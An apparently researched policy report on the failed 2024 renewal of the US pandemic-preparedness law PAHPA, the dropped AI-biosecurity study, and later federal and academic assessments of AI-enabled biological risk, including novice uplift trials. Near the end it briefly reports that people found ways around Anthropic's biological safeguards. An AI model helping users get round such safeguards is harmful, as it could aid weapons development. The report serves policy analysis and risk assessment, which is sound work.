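In December 2024, negotiators from both parties agreed on a full renewal of PAHPA and put it into a bill to keep the government open. House Republican leaders released the bill, H.R. 10445, on 17 December and abandoned it the next day, after Elon Musk and President-elect Donald Trump attacked it. Neither chamber voted on it. Negotiators had already dropped the AI study that was in the HELP Committee's bill, so passing H.R. 10445 would not have enacted that provision.

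H.R. 10445 was a continuing resolution, a stopgap spending bill, with many other provisions attached. Its table of contents lists disaster aid, hotel fees, semiconductor supply chains and music tourism (U.S. Congress, 2024). The health division had ten titles. Title VI renewed PAHPA, and Title V renewed the SUPPORT Act, the opioid law that had also expired in September 2023.

### The terms of the agreement

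A draft of the health division by the U.S. Congress (2024), dated the evening of 16 December, lists the same PAHPA sections as the released bill and includes their full text. The negotiators set funding levels between the parties' 2023 positions or slightly above them. The draft would have authorized $1.1 billion for the stockpile in fiscal year 2025 and $1.21 billion in 2026, more than in Richard Hudson's House bill but well below what the Democrats had wanted. BARDA would have received the amount both sides had proposed, and grants to state and local health departments would have risen to the figure in Hudson's other bill as it stood before the committee amended it.

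The Democrats seem to have given up on drug shortages in exchange for this, the issue that had divided the House committee in 2023. The HELP Committee's bill, S. 2333, had a title on shortages that would have given manufacturers ten business days to warn regulators when they expected to run short. Nothing like it appears in Title VI or in the package's separate title on the Food and Drug Administration. The bargain is inferred from these texts, as no negotiator has publicly described it.

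Chip Roy and other conservatives had asked for a ban on federal money for gain-of-function research, but section 629A was narrower. Like section 406 of the Senate bill, it covered only work on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the President could have waived it early in an outbreak. It would have barred HHS from funding such work by foreign organizations in China, North Korea, Russia and Iran, and the Director of National Intelligence could have added other countries on evidence of malicious intent. Roy had also wanted a return to pre-pandemic funding, but the package would have set funding above that level.

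Most of the authorizations would have lasted only until 31 December 2026, while S. 2333 and Hudson's bill on ASPR ran through fiscal year 2028. The shorter term would have helped anyone with a new proposal, because Congress would have faced another PAHPA deadline at the end of 2026 and could have added a provision on AI then.

### What remained of the biosecurity title

Negotiators kept two of the seven sections from the Senate bill's biosecurity title and moved them into a part of Title VI on federal planning.

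| Section of S. 2333 | Subject | December 2024 package |
|---|---|---|
| 401 | Variants and synthetic versions of controlled pathogens | Dropped |
| 402 | Anonymous reporting of laboratory accidents | Dropped |
| 403 | Review of the rules on risky research | Dropped |
| 404 | Regional biocontainment laboratories | Kept as section 629 |
| 405 | Guidance on screening DNA orders | Dropped |
| 406 | Research in countries of concern | Kept in a different form as section 629A |
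| 407 | National Academies study of AI threats | Dropped |

Section 629 would have authorized $52 million a year for at least 12 laboratories equipped to study dangerous microbes. The laboratories would also have provided extra research capacity in an outbreak.

The five dropped sections all dealt with government oversight of biological risks. The two remaining sections funded laboratories and restricted grants abroad. The AI study therefore seems to have been dropped along with other oversight measures, not singled out. Those measures included the DNA screening guidance and the wider pathogen controls, which would have done more to protect against an attacker.

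Title VI also left out provisions from other parts of the Senate bill. The Senate HELP Committee's summary of the bill lists several of these, including a pilot program to publish outbreak data in near real time, an advisory committee on public health communication, and a Government Accountability Office study of the policies used against COVID-19. The summary lists 49 sections, while Title VI has 31, not counting its short title, although some of the difference is due to sections being merged.

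### The search for AI in the full text

Title VI never mentions AI, even in the three sections where it would have fitted most easily. The subject could have been kept without a section of its own, through a few words in an amendment to existing law.

Section 621 stands out because it would have amended the paragraph on which the Risk Assessment Act depended. The negotiators added the director of the White House pandemic office to the officials who help ASPR assess national security threats, but did not change what the assessments cover. They also rewrote the requirement for ASPR's two-year countermeasures plan, splitting the plan into a strategy and an implementation plan due within 180 days of the strategy. They did not mention AI in either place, though doing so would have taken one line.

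Section 622 would have updated the National Health Security Strategy, where the Risk Assessment Act suggested ASPR might summarize its findings. The section would have added goals on natural disasters, places where infections spread easily, and the resilience of health care systems to cyberattacks. The cybersecurity goal probably came from the House, because Hudson's bill had one and the HELP Committee's summary does not mention it. So the negotiators were willing to add a digital threat to the strategy, at least when one of the bills already included it.

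Section 625 covered the stockpile and the formal findings that an agent is a material threat. When HHS bought a product against a biological agent, it would have had to report whether the agent was especially likely to become resistant to the product or evade it. The strategy bill similarly addressed microbes designed to resist treatment. The clause would have applied whatever the cause of the resistance, but it did not require anyone to determine whether AI made such microbes easier to design.

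The package contained two other studies from the National Academies, so reluctance to commission outside studies is not a very good explanation for the omission of the AI study. One, in section 702, was on premature births, the subject of a bill that Anna Eshoo had taken through the House committee in 2023. The other was Bernie Sanders's study of drug prizes, which appears in the released bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Further Continuing Appropriations and Disaster Relief Supplemental Appropriations Act, 2025* (2024). The prizes study lost its funding and firm deadline, which made its terms as loose as the AI study's had been, but it stayed in the bill.

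The package did address AI in its commerce division, which included the Take It Down Act. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House's bipartisan task force on AI published a report with more than 150 findings and recommendations on the same day House leaders released the package, according to the accounting firm EY (2024).

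The AI study was dropped at some point between September 2023, when Sanders reported the Senate bill, and the draft of 16 December 2024. No public account explains why. There are three plausible reasons, any of which would have been enough to remove a provision that no one was actively defending. Neither House bill had a matching provision, so the House negotiators had nothing of their own to protect. Sanders, as chairman of the HELP Committee, was much better placed to save the prizes study than Edward Markey was to save the AI study. By late 2024 the National Academies were also already studying AI and biology at the government's request, which would have made section 407 look redundant.

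### From agreement to collapse, 17 to 21 December

Government funding was due to run out at the end of Friday, 20 December. On Tuesday the 17th, Tom Cole, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, introduced H.R. 10445, a bill of more than 1,500 pages. Since the previous evening's draft, the health division had gained one section, on health insurance for members of Congress.

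On Wednesday, 18 December, Musk, whom Trump had chosen to help lead an effort to cut federal spending, began posting against the bill early in the morning and wrote that members who voted for it deserved to lose their seats. He objected mainly to its length and cost, but one complaint concerned PAHPA. He said the bill would fund bioweapon laboratories, apparently referring to the regional laboratories in section 629, whose stated purpose was research to prepare for and respond to dangerous agents. That afternoon Trump and Vice President-elect JD Vance called for a bill that made no concessions to the Democrats and raised the federal debt limit, an issue they wanted Congress to settle while Joe Biden was still President. The agreement had collapsed by the evening.

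On Thursday, 19 December, Republican leaders brought out a much shorter replacement, H.R. 10515, which Trump endorsed. It suspended the debt limit for two years. Its text, printed in the Congressional Record as *Further Continuing Appropriations and Disaster Relief Supplemental Appropriations Act, 2025*, reduced PAHPA to a section headed "National health security extensions". Cole moved to pass the bill under suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds majority. The House rejected it by 174–235, with 38 Republicans and nearly all Democrats against. Roy voted no because the bill raised borrowing without cutting spending, and Trump called for someone to challenge him in the next primary.

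On Friday, 20 December, Cole tried again with H.R. 10545, which left out the debt limit. The Congressional Record's *American Relief Act, 2025* (2024) shows that he used the same fast procedure, and the House passed the bill 366–34. All 34 opponents were Republicans.

**Saturday, 21 December.** The Senate passed it by 85–11 shortly after midnight, and Biden signed it later that day.

The new law, the American Relief Act, funded the government until 14 March 2025. It also extended some PAHPA authorities to 31 March, according to *December* (2024), an update from the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO). ASTHO regretted that the law did not reauthorize the hospital preparedness program or the grants to state and local health departments. *Continuing Resolution Extends Government Funding and Health Provisions*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, likewise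 describes the health provisions as limited in number.

Trump wanted to change the terms of the spending deal, and House leaders removed almost everything except funding because that was the quickest way to shorten the bill. Hardly anyone in this fight was arguing about pandemic preparedness. Roy had complained a year earlier about reauthorizations tucked into large bills. Including the PAHPA renewal in the package had got it past such objections in the House, but it also meant that a dispute over other matters could kill the renewal.

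### What the collapse cost the AI proposals

Negotiators dropped the AI study in private, leaving no public record of a dispute over it. The PAHPA renewal failed later, a day after its text was released, for reasons unrelated to AI. If Musk and Trump had not publicly opposed the spending package, Congress would probably have renewed PAHPA that week without any provision on AI.

Even if the negotiators had kept section 407, it would have been lost with the rest of Title VI.

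Even if Biden had signed a package containing section 407 on 21 December 2024, results would have come slowly. HHS would have had until 4 February 2025 to seek a contract with the National Academies. If the contract had been signed that day, the study would have been due by 4 February 2027, and the HHS report could have followed as late as February 2028.

The collapse hurt the AI proposals indirectly. Had the two-year renewal taken effect, members would have spent 2026 writing its successor to meet a fixed date, and they could have attached AI provisions to that bill. Instead, the renewal had no deadline that anyone took seriously.

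### Extensions without a renewal

Title VI would have extended powers, such as the authority to reassign state health staff, from the end of 2024 to the end of 2026. After it failed, Congress went back to extending them a few months at a time.

In March 2025, Congress again extended the surviving PAHPA provisions, this time until 30 September 2025. The extension was part of H.R. 1968, which funded the government for the rest of the fiscal year and is printed in the Congressional Record as *Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025* reports that neither chamber took further formal action on annual spending bills until House Republicans published a draft on 8 March, six days before the money ran out. The House passed the bill by 217–213 on 11 March,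 and the Senate passed it by 54–46 three days later. Republican leaders had written it without the Democrats, so they had little reason to include the bipartisan health agreement from December.

ASPR continued its work. Its November 2026 post *A Promise Kept on Saipan* credits PAHPA with allowing the agency to use regional coordinators who work with local hospitals before and during disasters. When Super Typhoon Sinlaku flooded one of the two dialysis centers on Saipan in 2026, the other took in its patients and then lost power. The coordinators helped get a generator to it, and no patient died.

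*Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, an article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center, puts the stockpile's 2026 funding at $750 million. That equals the amount authorized for 2023 and is well below the $1.21 billion in the failed package. Authorizing the larger amount would not have guaranteed the extra money, but it would have given the stockpile's supporters a higher figure to cite.

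### Attempts to revive the package in 2025

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, reintroduced much of the health agreement on 6 March 2025 as S. 891, with Sanders as the only co-sponsor named in the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan Health Care Act* (2025). The bill's PAHPA title keeps the agreement's sections and section numbers. None of the sections is about AI, according to the summary in the Senate Finance Committee's *The Bipartisan Health Care Act* (2025). Wyden also kept the old end dates, so a renewal passed in the spring of 2025 would have lasted less than two years.

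The summary still has the heading "Title IV—Strengthening Biosecurity" between two parts of the PAHPA title, with nothing under it. Title IV of the Senate bill had contained section 407. Staff had evidently reused the HELP Committee's old summary, deleted or moved the biosecurity sections, and forgotten to delete the heading. The heading confirms which text they started from but doesn't explain why staff made the changes.

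Reusing a negotiated text is sensible because each side has already accepted it, but here it made the AI study harder to include. The study was in S. 2333, the starting point in 2023, so anyone who wanted to remove it had to ask. Once Title VI became the starting point, someone had to ask for the study to be restored, and the published summary shows that no one had done so successfully.

LegiScan's *Bipartisan Health Care Act* (2025) records no action on S. 891 after the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee. The site labels the bill bipartisan, but its two sponsors are a Democrat and an independent who caucuses with the Democrats. Without a Republican sponsor in a Republican Senate, the bill served mostly to remind Republicans of what they had agreed to. The U.S. Congress' *Lower Costs for Everyday Americans Act* (2025), introduced in the House as H.R. 1768, opens with the same five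 sections on recycling, water and fuel as the December package, and it also failed to become law.

Congress later passed some parts of the December package separately, including the Take It Down Act in the spring of 2025 and a renewal of the SUPPORT Act, an opioid law, later that year. The SUPPORT Act had expired on the same day as PAHPA's authorizations and had been dropped from the same package, so the loss of that package does not fully explain why PAHPA was not renewed.

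### A new bill in 2026

Two members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's Health Subcommittee then began work on a new bill. They were Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican and physician who was the subcommittee's vice chair, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Early in 2026 they asked outside groups what the bill should contain. They called it the Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which keeps the earlier law's initials.

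The American Society for Microbiology, which represents more than 38,000 scientists and others in the field, replied on 18 February. In its letter, which does not mention AI, ASM (2026) asked Congress to review the government's biosecurity powers, find gaps and overlaps, and produce a coordinated plan for overseeing research on pathogens. The proposed review is close to the one in section 403 of the 2023 Senate bill, one of the sections the negotiators had dropped. ASM also asked for $120 million a year to monitor wastewater for disease, six times the amount in the December package.

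The American Society for Microbiology named the wastewater and regional laboratory sections of the 2023 Senate bill as models, but did not name section 407, on the AI study. This is only one letter, and microbiologists have obvious reasons to put laboratories first. Still, the society discussed biosecurity at some length and knew the Senate bill, so it evidently did not expect a renewal to include the AI study.

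Trahan and Dunn introduced their bill on 24 November 2026. In the announcement, U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), Trahan mentions measles and influenza, while Dunn mentions new strains of Ebola, reports of a suspected plague incident in Russia, and Iran's nuclear ambitions. Both talk about hospitals, countermeasures or the stockpile, and neither refers to AI. This suggests that AI was not among their main arguments for the bill, three years after Markey and Ted Budd had based their whole case on it. The bill may still have an AI provision, since an announcement could easily omit a short study like the one in section 407.

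A small proposal that Trahan led in 2023 survived into later bills. Her Disease X Act was named after the standard label for an unknown future pandemic, and the HELP Committee used the same term to describe its section on countermeasures for whole families of viruses. Hudson's House bill contained similar language, the December negotiators kept it as section 626, and Wyden included it in S. 891. The idea was in both the Senate and House bills before negotiations began, whereas the AI study had the support of only one committee in one chamber.

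### Pending bills and the end of the 119th Congress

Bills expire if they have not become law by the end of a two-year Congress, so BillTrack50's *Further Continuing Appropriations and Disaster Relief Supplemental Appropriations Act, 2025* (2024) lists H.R. 10445 as dead on 3 January 2025, although House leaders had abandoned it more than two weeks earlier. The Trahan–Dunn bill, Budd and Markey's strategy bill (S. 501) and S. 891 will all lapse when the present Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, unless they become law first.

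Trahan and Dunn introduced their bill with 40 days left in the Congress, too few for the usual subcommittee vote, committee vote, passage by the House and agreement with the Senate. The bill could still be added to a year-end law, as the 2024 agreement nearly was, but that agreement rested on committee work from the year before. The new bill is more realistically a draft for the next Congress. Members can reintroduce the same text in January under a new number, and the comments they have collected will still be useful.

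The HELP Committee's 17–3 vote in 2023 has no formal effect in 2027, so a new bill needs new sponsors and a new markup. This is less of a setback for the AI proposals than it sounds, because they had made no formal progress since that vote. A new markup is also the simplest place to add a study or an assessment, before the leaders of the two committees begin to trade provisions.

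## Assessments of AI and biological risk made without the bills

Federal agencies and outside researchers did much of the assessment that the AI bills called for. HHS played only a small part, and no department appears to have published the matching plan for a public health response. The work began with an executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, a month after the PAHPA deadline. Biden ordered two studies of AI and biological risk from the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Department.

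### The Homeland Security report

According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Homeland Security had to identify the types of AI model that posed the greatest chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and to recommend rules and safety tests for them. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished its 24-page report in late April 2024 and released it on 21 June, MeriTalk reported. The White House had an assessment about six months after asking for one, whereas Congress might have waited until 2026 for an optional summary under the Risk Assessment Act.

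The office thought that AI tools could help attackers learn how to make and deliver chemical and biological weapons. Attackers would still need a laboratory, but the office warned that "cloud labs", which customers operate remotely, might let them do part of the work anonymously. The report also covers accidents, as the Risk Assessment Act would have. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) quotes a passage on "intentional and unintentional dangerous research outcomes".

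FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describes the office's proposals, which included:

- keeping sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to a pathogen's ability to cause disease, out of public databases that AI developers might use for training;
- setting standards for answers that language models should never give;
- having outside experts test models before release, and collecting reports of hazards afterwards;
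- training those testers on particular threats, after background checks or security clearances;
- adding AI to the implementation plan for the National Biodefense Strategy.

Several of these recommendations concerned AI developers and the owners of biological data, and the Markey–Budd bills placed no duties on either group. But none was binding, and the office acknowledged that the country had no overarching legal framework for overseeing AI research.

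One planned follow-up was similar to what the Risk Assessment Act proposed. A department spokesperson told Nextgov that the office would include AI in its existing threat and risk assessments, and in its planning and purchasing for federal, state and local partners. Under Project BioShield, Homeland Security's findings about threats help determine what HHS buys, so AI could have influenced the stockpile. However, the office had only announced an intention, which a later administration could drop without asking Congress.

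### The National Academies study

The White House order gave the Secretary of Defense 120 days to hire the National Academies for the other study. The study had to cover how AI could increase biological risks, how it could reduce them, and the dangers of training AI on biological data that the government holds or pays for. The Secretary could add questions about AI and synthetic biology.

The result was the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Fuller (2025) announced it that March in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*. Even if Congress had renewed PAHPA on time and included section 407, that section's study would not have been due for another eight months.

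The committee reviewed published research and held three public meetings between August and October 2024, but used no classified information. The National Academies describe the report as an account of what the technology can do, not a threat assessment, so the committee did not estimate who might attack or how likely an attack was. It mainly asked how much AI adds to what people could already do, which it called "capability uplift".

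The committee divided biological engineering into four stages: designing, building, testing and learning from the results. AI tools helped most with design. They did not necessarily make the physical work easier, although better automated laboratories might change that.

The committee then considered three kinds of misuse. Existing tools could already design and redesign toxins, but the harm would probably stay local. An attacker trying to make an existing pathogen more harmful might use AI to predict some specific features, but the data were too limited and the biology too complicated for the tools to do this reliably. No tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. It thought this ability would add the most to the risk of an epidemic or pandemic if AI ever acquired it.

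These findings describe the tools of late 2024, and the committee expected them to go out of date, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy based on watching for new data. It reasoned that major advances would need large datasets first, just as AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, learned from about 200,000 known structures in a public database. Under this strategy, for example, if scientists established clear links between viral sequences and disease severity, officials should test whether AI models could use those links to design more harmful viruses.

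Panjabi's three signals for action, proposed in 2026, follow similar logic but would appear later, when people were already using AI in the laboratory or ordering AI-designed DNA. Watching the data could give an earlier warning, but it would work less well if a developer assembled a dataset privately or if models learned to do more with existing data.

The committee assigned the if-then strategy to the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department. Its recommendations for HHS were mostly about using AI for defense. It advised BARDA and the National Institutes of Health to fund AI tools for developing countermeasures, and the CDC to help build networks for detecting outbreaks. It also advised BARDA to help set up a partnership with industry, modeled partly on the COVID-19 vaccine program Operation Warp Speed, that the government could activate quickly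 in an emergency.

### How much of section 407 the study covered

Although the study may have made section 407 look redundant, the two overlapped much less than their subjects suggest.

| | Section 407 | The 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Department responsible | HHS | Defense |
| Official recipients | Two congressional committees | Defense Department and White House officials, and the head of a federal data council |
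| Threats | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Mainly biological agents that spread; also toxins |
| AI systems | Named open-source and large language models | Tools trained on biological data; no general chatbots |
| What HHS and other departments are responsible for and able to do | Required | Not requested |
| Federal work under way | Summary required | Not requested; the report lists tasks from one presidential memorandum |
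| Gaps in federal responsibilities and capabilities | Required | Not requested |
| Recommendations | Required | Required |
| Benefits of AI for biosecurity | Not specifically required | Required |
| Risks from government datasets | Not specifically required | Required |
| Follow-up | HHS report within a year | None required |

The study gave a good answer to part of section 407's first item, on how advances in AI could create dangers. The committee considered general-purpose chatbots, which had caused much of the alarm in Congress in 2023, only as a possible future way to operate specialist tools.

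The largest difference in the table is what each study covered. Section 407 would have had the National Academies examine whether HHS and other departments were prepared. The Defense Department's study examined the technology and made recommendations on preparedness without reviewing how well HHS was doing its job. Members of Congress could read the published report, but no department was required to send them a response.

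### What ended with the order

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Homeland Security had already finished its report, and the National Academies published theirs two months later, so the revocation mainly affected the order's continuing duties.

Biden's executive order had required Homeland Security to test how well DNA suppliers screen purchases and to report the results to the White House every year. It also required agencies to review their own data for anything that could help AI contribute to weapons. If officials had written the guidelines for these reviews by their deadline, agencies would have had until 22 January 2025 to carry them out. Trump revoked the order two days earlier. Agencies could continue the work but no longer had to.

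The White House later revived a third duty in a new form. Under Biden's order, agencies were to require the researchers they funded to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed a federal screening framework. The Congressional Research Service reports that the November 2026 screening policy again sets a condition on research funding, requiring recipients to buy from certified suppliers. This requirement is stronger than the voluntary guidance in the Senate's 2023 renewal bill. But it does not cover buyers without federal funding, and the policy makes suppliers and customers responsible, not necessarily the developers of AI design tools.

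The July 2026 policy on high-risk research also deals mainly with physical work. It covers plans to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer. Purely computational research, including the development of design models, remains allowed unless it involves a country or other entity of concern.

The Markey–Budd bills would have written ASPR's duties into law, which a President cannot revoke by order. That was their main advantage over Biden's executive order, although his order produced results much sooner.

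### What HHS and ASPR did

HHS does not appear to have published a strategy for responding to AI-enabled biological threats, the document that S. 2346 would have required. HHS may have written one and kept it classified, but ASPR's two main public plans contain no sign of it.

ASPR's *National Health Security Strategy 2023–2026* mentions the danger in one sentence, which describes AI and machine learning as technologies that "could enable the development of new bioweapons that complicate detection". None of the strategy's 11 objectives addresses this risk. Cyberattacks, by contrast, have their own section in the description of threats and their own objective. The strategy calls for countermeasures that work against unknown threats, but ASPR does not estimate how much AI increases the need for them.

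This edition predates the Markey–Budd bills, so ASPR had noticed the problem without their prompting. A similar sentence in the next edition might have been accepted as the summary that the Risk Assessment Act suggested.

In January 2026, ASPR (2026) announced a strategic plan for fiscal years 2026 to 2029. One objective is to use AI "where proven effective" to improve threat assessment and patient care. Another is to regularly assess new and emerging threats to guide spending on countermeasures. The plan does not mention AI-enabled weapons, though ASPR could examine them under the second objective and may be doing so.

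BARDA is putting the first idea into practice. ASPR's *Ushering in a New Era in Ambulatory Care* describes its partnership with a company to develop rapid blood tests that use AI, so that clinics can diagnose infections without sending samples to a hospital laboratory. Faster diagnosis would be useful in any outbreak, but it doesn't show whether AI has made a deliberate outbreak more likely or which agents ASPR should prepare for.

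### Testing moves to the Commerce Department

Biden gave the job of testing AI models to the Commerce Department, and it stayed there under Trump. In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, and the National Academies' report lists its biological tasks. Commerce's AI Safety Institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two advanced models, including tests of whether they could speed up the development of biological weapons. The Energy Department was to set up a pilot project for classified testing. HHS had supporting roles, such as helping to develop good practice for publishing biological models and using powerful computers to improve biosecurity.

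The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House told CAISI to work with national security agencies and research institutions to build and maintain evaluations of national security risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed this and said it had asked the government to make biological risks a priority for CAISI. The center, which had endorsed the Risk Assessment Act, urged CAISI to concentrate on model abilities that could lead to a pandemic, because nobody could test for every harmful use of biology.

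Proposals in Congress divide the work in the same way. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan circulated a draft law that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would have the center evaluate AI systems and examine ways to stop people from using them to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Secretary of Commerce would have to consult the White House science office and the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security when setting up the center, but would not have to consult HHS.

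The draft defines a catastrophic risk partly as a model giving help that "is not publicly available" with such a weapon, where the result could be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. An evaluator would therefore have to compare the model with what people can already find. This is an important improvement on the 2023 Risk Assessment Act, which did not require that comparison.

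However, the draft's audits apply to developers of large, general-purpose models. A specialist tool trained only on biological data would probably fall outside the draft's definition of a "frontier model", though CAISI could still evaluate it.

Two Senate bills described by the Congressional Research Service would also assign work to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. S. 3952 would have the institute develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, with some attention to weapons, and S. 4069 would have it set standards for biological datasets used in AI. Trahan's own PAHPA renewal bill deals with preparedness separately.

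Commerce has the expertise to do the testing, but none of these measures guarantees that an alarming result would lead ASPR to change its list of priority threats. Naming HHS among the departments to consult would be a simple first step.

### The House hearing of December 2025

On 17 December 2025 the oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI and biology. The committee also handles PAHPA, so members could have connected the two subjects, but they largely did not, judging by the majority's published excerpts and the senior Democrat's statement.

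The subcommittee's chairman, John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and physician, said the government must keep checking whether its safeguards and reporting systems were adequate. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* quotes Dan Crenshaw, who had co-sponsored the Risk Assessment Act, asking about "the good parts" of AI. A witness named McKnight replied that design tools could also help defenders work out what an unfamiliar genetic sequence does.

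Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, asked about early warning. McKnight described sequencing DNA from samples taken at airports and other sites, and a program that estimates whether someone has engineered an organism. This exchange was the closest to the strategy bill's focus on public health capabilities. Pannu, another witness, wanted Congress to require screening of DNA orders nationwide, as a May 2025 White House order had proposed.

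Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to the choice of topic. Pallone (2025), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, said he had "very real concerns" about AI and biological weapons, but argued that the administration had badly damaged the public health system that would have to deal with any outbreak, natural or AI-assisted. He accused the administration of undermining vaccines and freezing or canceling thousands of research grants, and complained that the majority had held no hearing on a measles outbreak in at least 13 states.

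This was a partisan speech, and Pallone did not try to measure the damage. His central point is still sound, since a government cannot respond well to an engineered virus if its ordinary public health system is weak. But neither his prepared statement nor the majority's excerpts mention that PAHPA's authorizations had expired more than two years earlier.

### What the trials found

Since the 2023 MIT classroom exercise, researchers have compared people using AI with people using only the internet. The results depend heavily on whether the task is done on a computer or in a laboratory.

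The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomized trial that the research group Active Site ran between June and August 2025. Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the process of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.

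*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). Those figures represent about four and five people respectively, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completion. The AI group did better on 16 of 17 measures of progress, which suggests some benefit at earlier stages, although Active Site cautions that the trend was not statistically significant.

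Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Beginners with access to models of that generation still struggled with laboratory work. Such work evidently takes more than knowing the answers, and a novice may also fail to ask the right questions.

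*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, compared beginners using AI with beginners using only the internet on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Despite the models' safeguards, beginners with AI did significantly better than those without it, and on some tasks they outperformed experts.

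AI also appears to help with planning. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, now based at the Atlantic Council think tank, cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds used advanced AI to write plans for acquiring biological weapons. It reports that their plans were significantly stronger than those of people without AI, but gives no figures. Someone with a better plan would still need materials and practical skill to make a weapon.

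None of this establishes how likely an attack is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. But they were estimating a very rare event, and there is little experience to test their estimates against.

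### Which questions now have answers

The Risk Assessment Act's basic question was whether AI could help someone develop a dangerous agent. AI can help with the knowledge and planning involved. The best trial of laboratory work by beginners found no clear advantage from using AI, but it tested models from mid-2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, and the result may not hold for them.

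The evidence on design tools is also mixed. The National Academies found in 2025 that AI could help design toxins that evade the screening of DNA orders. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense reports that researchers confirmed this weakness later that year by using AI to redesign dangerous proteins. Most commercial screening programs failed to detect the new sequences. An assessment based on the tools of 2024 is too old to show whether AI can now design a virus capable of causing a pandemic.

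Two subjects in the 2023 proposals have received less attention. The trials described above all concern biology, so they do not cover chemical weapons, which the Risk Assessment Act specifically included. They also do not measure whether AI makes accidents more likely in legitimate laboratories.

According to the commission, as of July 2026 no federal framework required developers to evaluate biological risks before releasing a model. The commission wants the government to share threat information with developers and gain access to their most advanced models. Safeguards inside the models only partly address the risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that in September 2026 Anthropic reported that people had found ways around its biological safeguards, although they were working scientists and the company did not accuse them of intending harm.

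The largest gap is in public health readiness. No published federal assessment appears to set the goals or identify the weaknesses that the strategy bill asked for. It is still unclear how quickly public laboratories would recognize an AI-altered pathogen, which stockpiled drugs it might resist, or how much earlier officials would need to act if attacks became more frequent.

The Belfer Center argues that outbreak detection is too reactive because health departments often identify a threat only after it has started to spread. The Bipartisan Commission wants AI-assisted surveillance, faster development of countermeasures and better ways to tell whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate.

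These are sensible proposals, but an outside group cannot set targets for HHS or decide what it should cut to pay for them. HHS can do both without a new law, in the National Health Security Strategy due in 2026.
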